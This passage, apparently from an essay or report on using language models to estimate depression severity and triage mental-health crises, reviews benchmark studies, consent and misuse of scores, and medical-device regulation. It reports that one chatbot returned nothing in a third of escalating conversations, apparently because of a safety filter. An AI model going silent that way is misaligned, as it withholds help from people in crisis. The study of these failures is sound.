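Without a clinician, the software has to act on its own. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October 2026, describes research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. The research appears to be *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and listed what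 a good reply to each should contain. A panel of three language models then marked the replies of 25 chatbots. The panel's marks matched clinicians' marks at least as well as the clinicians' marks matched one another.

When a chatbot met every requirement for recognising a crisis, it missed at least one required step toward help 35.3% of the time. The best chatbot, Muse Spark 1.2, did so 15.9% of the time. However, Rein and colleagues checked 200 of the incomplete responses and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, even if it was generic or came earlier in the conversation. If that share holds for all incomplete responses, the chatbots offered no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they fully recognised.

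Replies hardly improved as the danger grew, which is more worrying for triage. The average score was 0.70 when the user was planning self-harm and 0.72 when they were acting on it. One model returned nothing in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, apparently because of a safety filter, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

Developers may be able to fix this. Rein and colleagues showed the models better replies alongside their own. In most cases the models correctly identified which reply met a stated requirement but still didn't rate it as the better message. The failure therefore seems to come more from what the models treat as a good answer than from misunderstanding the situation.

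The problem was worse in advice about depression in older people. *Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three chatbots on 90 invented questions from older adults and their relatives, a third of which described an emergency. Psychiatrists judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Seed2.0 Pro |
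|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, all 90 questions | 78.9% | 72.2% | 60.0% |
| Acceptable answers, 30 high-risk questions | 63.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| Under-triage, 30 high-risk questions | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Consistent advice when asked again | 90.0% | 83.3% | 73.3% |

Every high-risk question called for an immediate response, the highest of the five urgency levels, so the models could misjudge urgency only by recommending too slow a response (under-triage). Even the best of these models under-triaged 5 of the 30 emergencies, and with so few questions its true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%. Xiao and colleagues also found the models weak at recognising indirect signs of risk. Older people may express suicidal feelings through hopelessness or by putting their affairs in order, without mentioning suicide. Detection can therefore become more sensitive as depression gets more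 severe, even as the advice that follows becomes less reliable.

Supporters of severity estimates can reasonably reply that the model doesn't have to choose what to do, because a triage service can attach a fixed action to each result. Limbic Access, for example, sends an alert when someone reports suicidal intent. But a severity score doesn't show whether someone has a suicide plan or is refusing to eat, so an action based only on the score can miss these dangers. Researchers could test the link between severity and action more directly by using the design of *Please Reach Out* (2026). It adapts prompts from depression and anxiety questionnaires to vary the symptom and its severity, and counts how often each model suggests professional help.

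### Consent and later use of the score

Software can now calculate a depression score in the background while someone talks to a chatbot or calls their insurer about a bill. These passive estimates are attractive for finding people who never ask for help. However, the person talking or calling may not expect to be scored, whereas someone who refers themselves to a clinic expects questions about their mood.

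People seem open to digital tools that they choose to use. In a NICE questionnaire for people who had used Talking Therapies, 82% of 433 respondents were willing to use one before an assessment, although some were concerned about privacy. Patients advising NICE objected to software making implicit judgements about their mental health. People who are willing to fill in a form on a clinic's website may not be willing to have their old conversations rated.

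Agreeing to one use of data doesn't mean agreeing to others. Limbic Access users agreed to a privacy policy that let the service use anonymised data for audits and research. StratCare patients agreed to clinicians using their answers to recommend a treatment. Neither agreement would make it fair for an insurer to raise someone's premium or for an employer to turn down an applicant. A severity score is especially easy to misuse because it fits in a single database field, can stay on record after the episode it describes has ended, and is shared without the conversation that would let the person dispute it.

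The risk is clearest when the organisation that holds the text has money at stake. The health plan in Karlin and colleagues' study, for example, could use such scores to offer members help sooner, but it could also use them to identify members who are likely to be expensive.

Supporters can reply that doctors' records contain equally sensitive information, and that the answer is to restrict its use rather than stop collecting it. This is reasonable in a health service whose staff have a professional duty of confidentiality. But the main US health privacy law covers healthcare providers and insurers, and usually not a company whose chatbot people use on their own. Employment law limits employers' medical inquiries, and health insurers can't charge more for an existing condition, but companies selling life or disability insurance can generally take mental illness into account.

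Fear of misuse could also make the estimates less accurate. People who think a conversation may affect their job or insurance will probably say less about how they feel, and models do poorly when people don't mention their symptoms, as earlier sections showed.

Rules for medical software address only part of this. In Britain, Limbic Access is a Class IIa medical device, which requires outside review, while Wysa's tool is Class I, for which manufacturers mostly certify their own products. NICE also requires both to pass the NHS's digital technology assessment. None of these approvals is a finding that ordering a waiting list by a language model's score improves care.

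In the European Union, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into Class IIa or higher under the medical device regulation of 2017. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists emergency patient triage and the pricing of life and health insurance as high-risk uses, which carry duties such as human oversight. Its ban on inferring emotions at work applies to systems that use biometric data such as a face or voice, so it may not cover a score based only on written messages.

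The US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but only if clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A fine-tuned model that gives only a score would be unlikely to meet that condition, and the exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

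### Three uses

Severity estimates can be used to add people to a review list without changing the existing queue. A high estimate then means only that someone phones the person to ask how they are. A false alarm leads to a short, unnecessary call, and a person whose severity the model underestimates is no worse off than before. This use doesn't need the estimate to be accurate across the whole scale, and it makes sense for people who have written or said something but haven't filled in a questionnaire. It could also identify people whose questionnaire answers contradict what they say in conversation.

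The evidence is good enough for a service to try using severity estimates in triage, provided that people know about the rating, staff have time for the calls, and staff do not treat a low estimate as a sign that someone is safe. If the calls take clinicians away from appointments, everyone else waits longer.

If a severity estimate can move people down a queue, an underestimate directly harms a person by taking away a place they would otherwise have had. The model tested on Ash's users scored 60% of severely depressed people below the severe band, so those at greatest risk of losing out include many whom the system should protect. The same objection applies to policies meant only to move people up if the number of appointments is fixed, because every person who moves ahead pushes others back.

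Using a language model's severity estimates to order a waiting list may still be defensible for people who have already had a safety assessment and would otherwise be seen in order of arrival. The service would need to test the model on its own patients and set a maximum wait that applies whatever the score. But a service that can do this could almost certainly collect the PHQ-9 too, and should order the routine list by those answers first. Current evidence doesn't justify moving someone down the list because of a model's estimate alone.

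One objection is that a severity score could replace a clinician's assessment, which covers much that the score leaves out, such as suicide plans and psychosis. Under England's Talking Therapies manual, services shouldn't assign a problem description until a clinician has carried out a full assessment, and clinical experts told NICE that turning people away without a full assessment is inconsistent with the manual. Limbic and Wysa both say their tools don't automatically exclude anyone.

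The argument for replacing a clinician's assessment with a model's is strongest where there is no clinician. Even a rough estimate might seem better than nothing there, and offering self-help to everyone who asks would do little harm. But the software would also have to decide who needs more than self-help and get them to it, with nobody checking. The chatbots in the late-life depression study gave too slow a response to between 5 and 11 of 30 emergencies, which is far too many for a system working alone.
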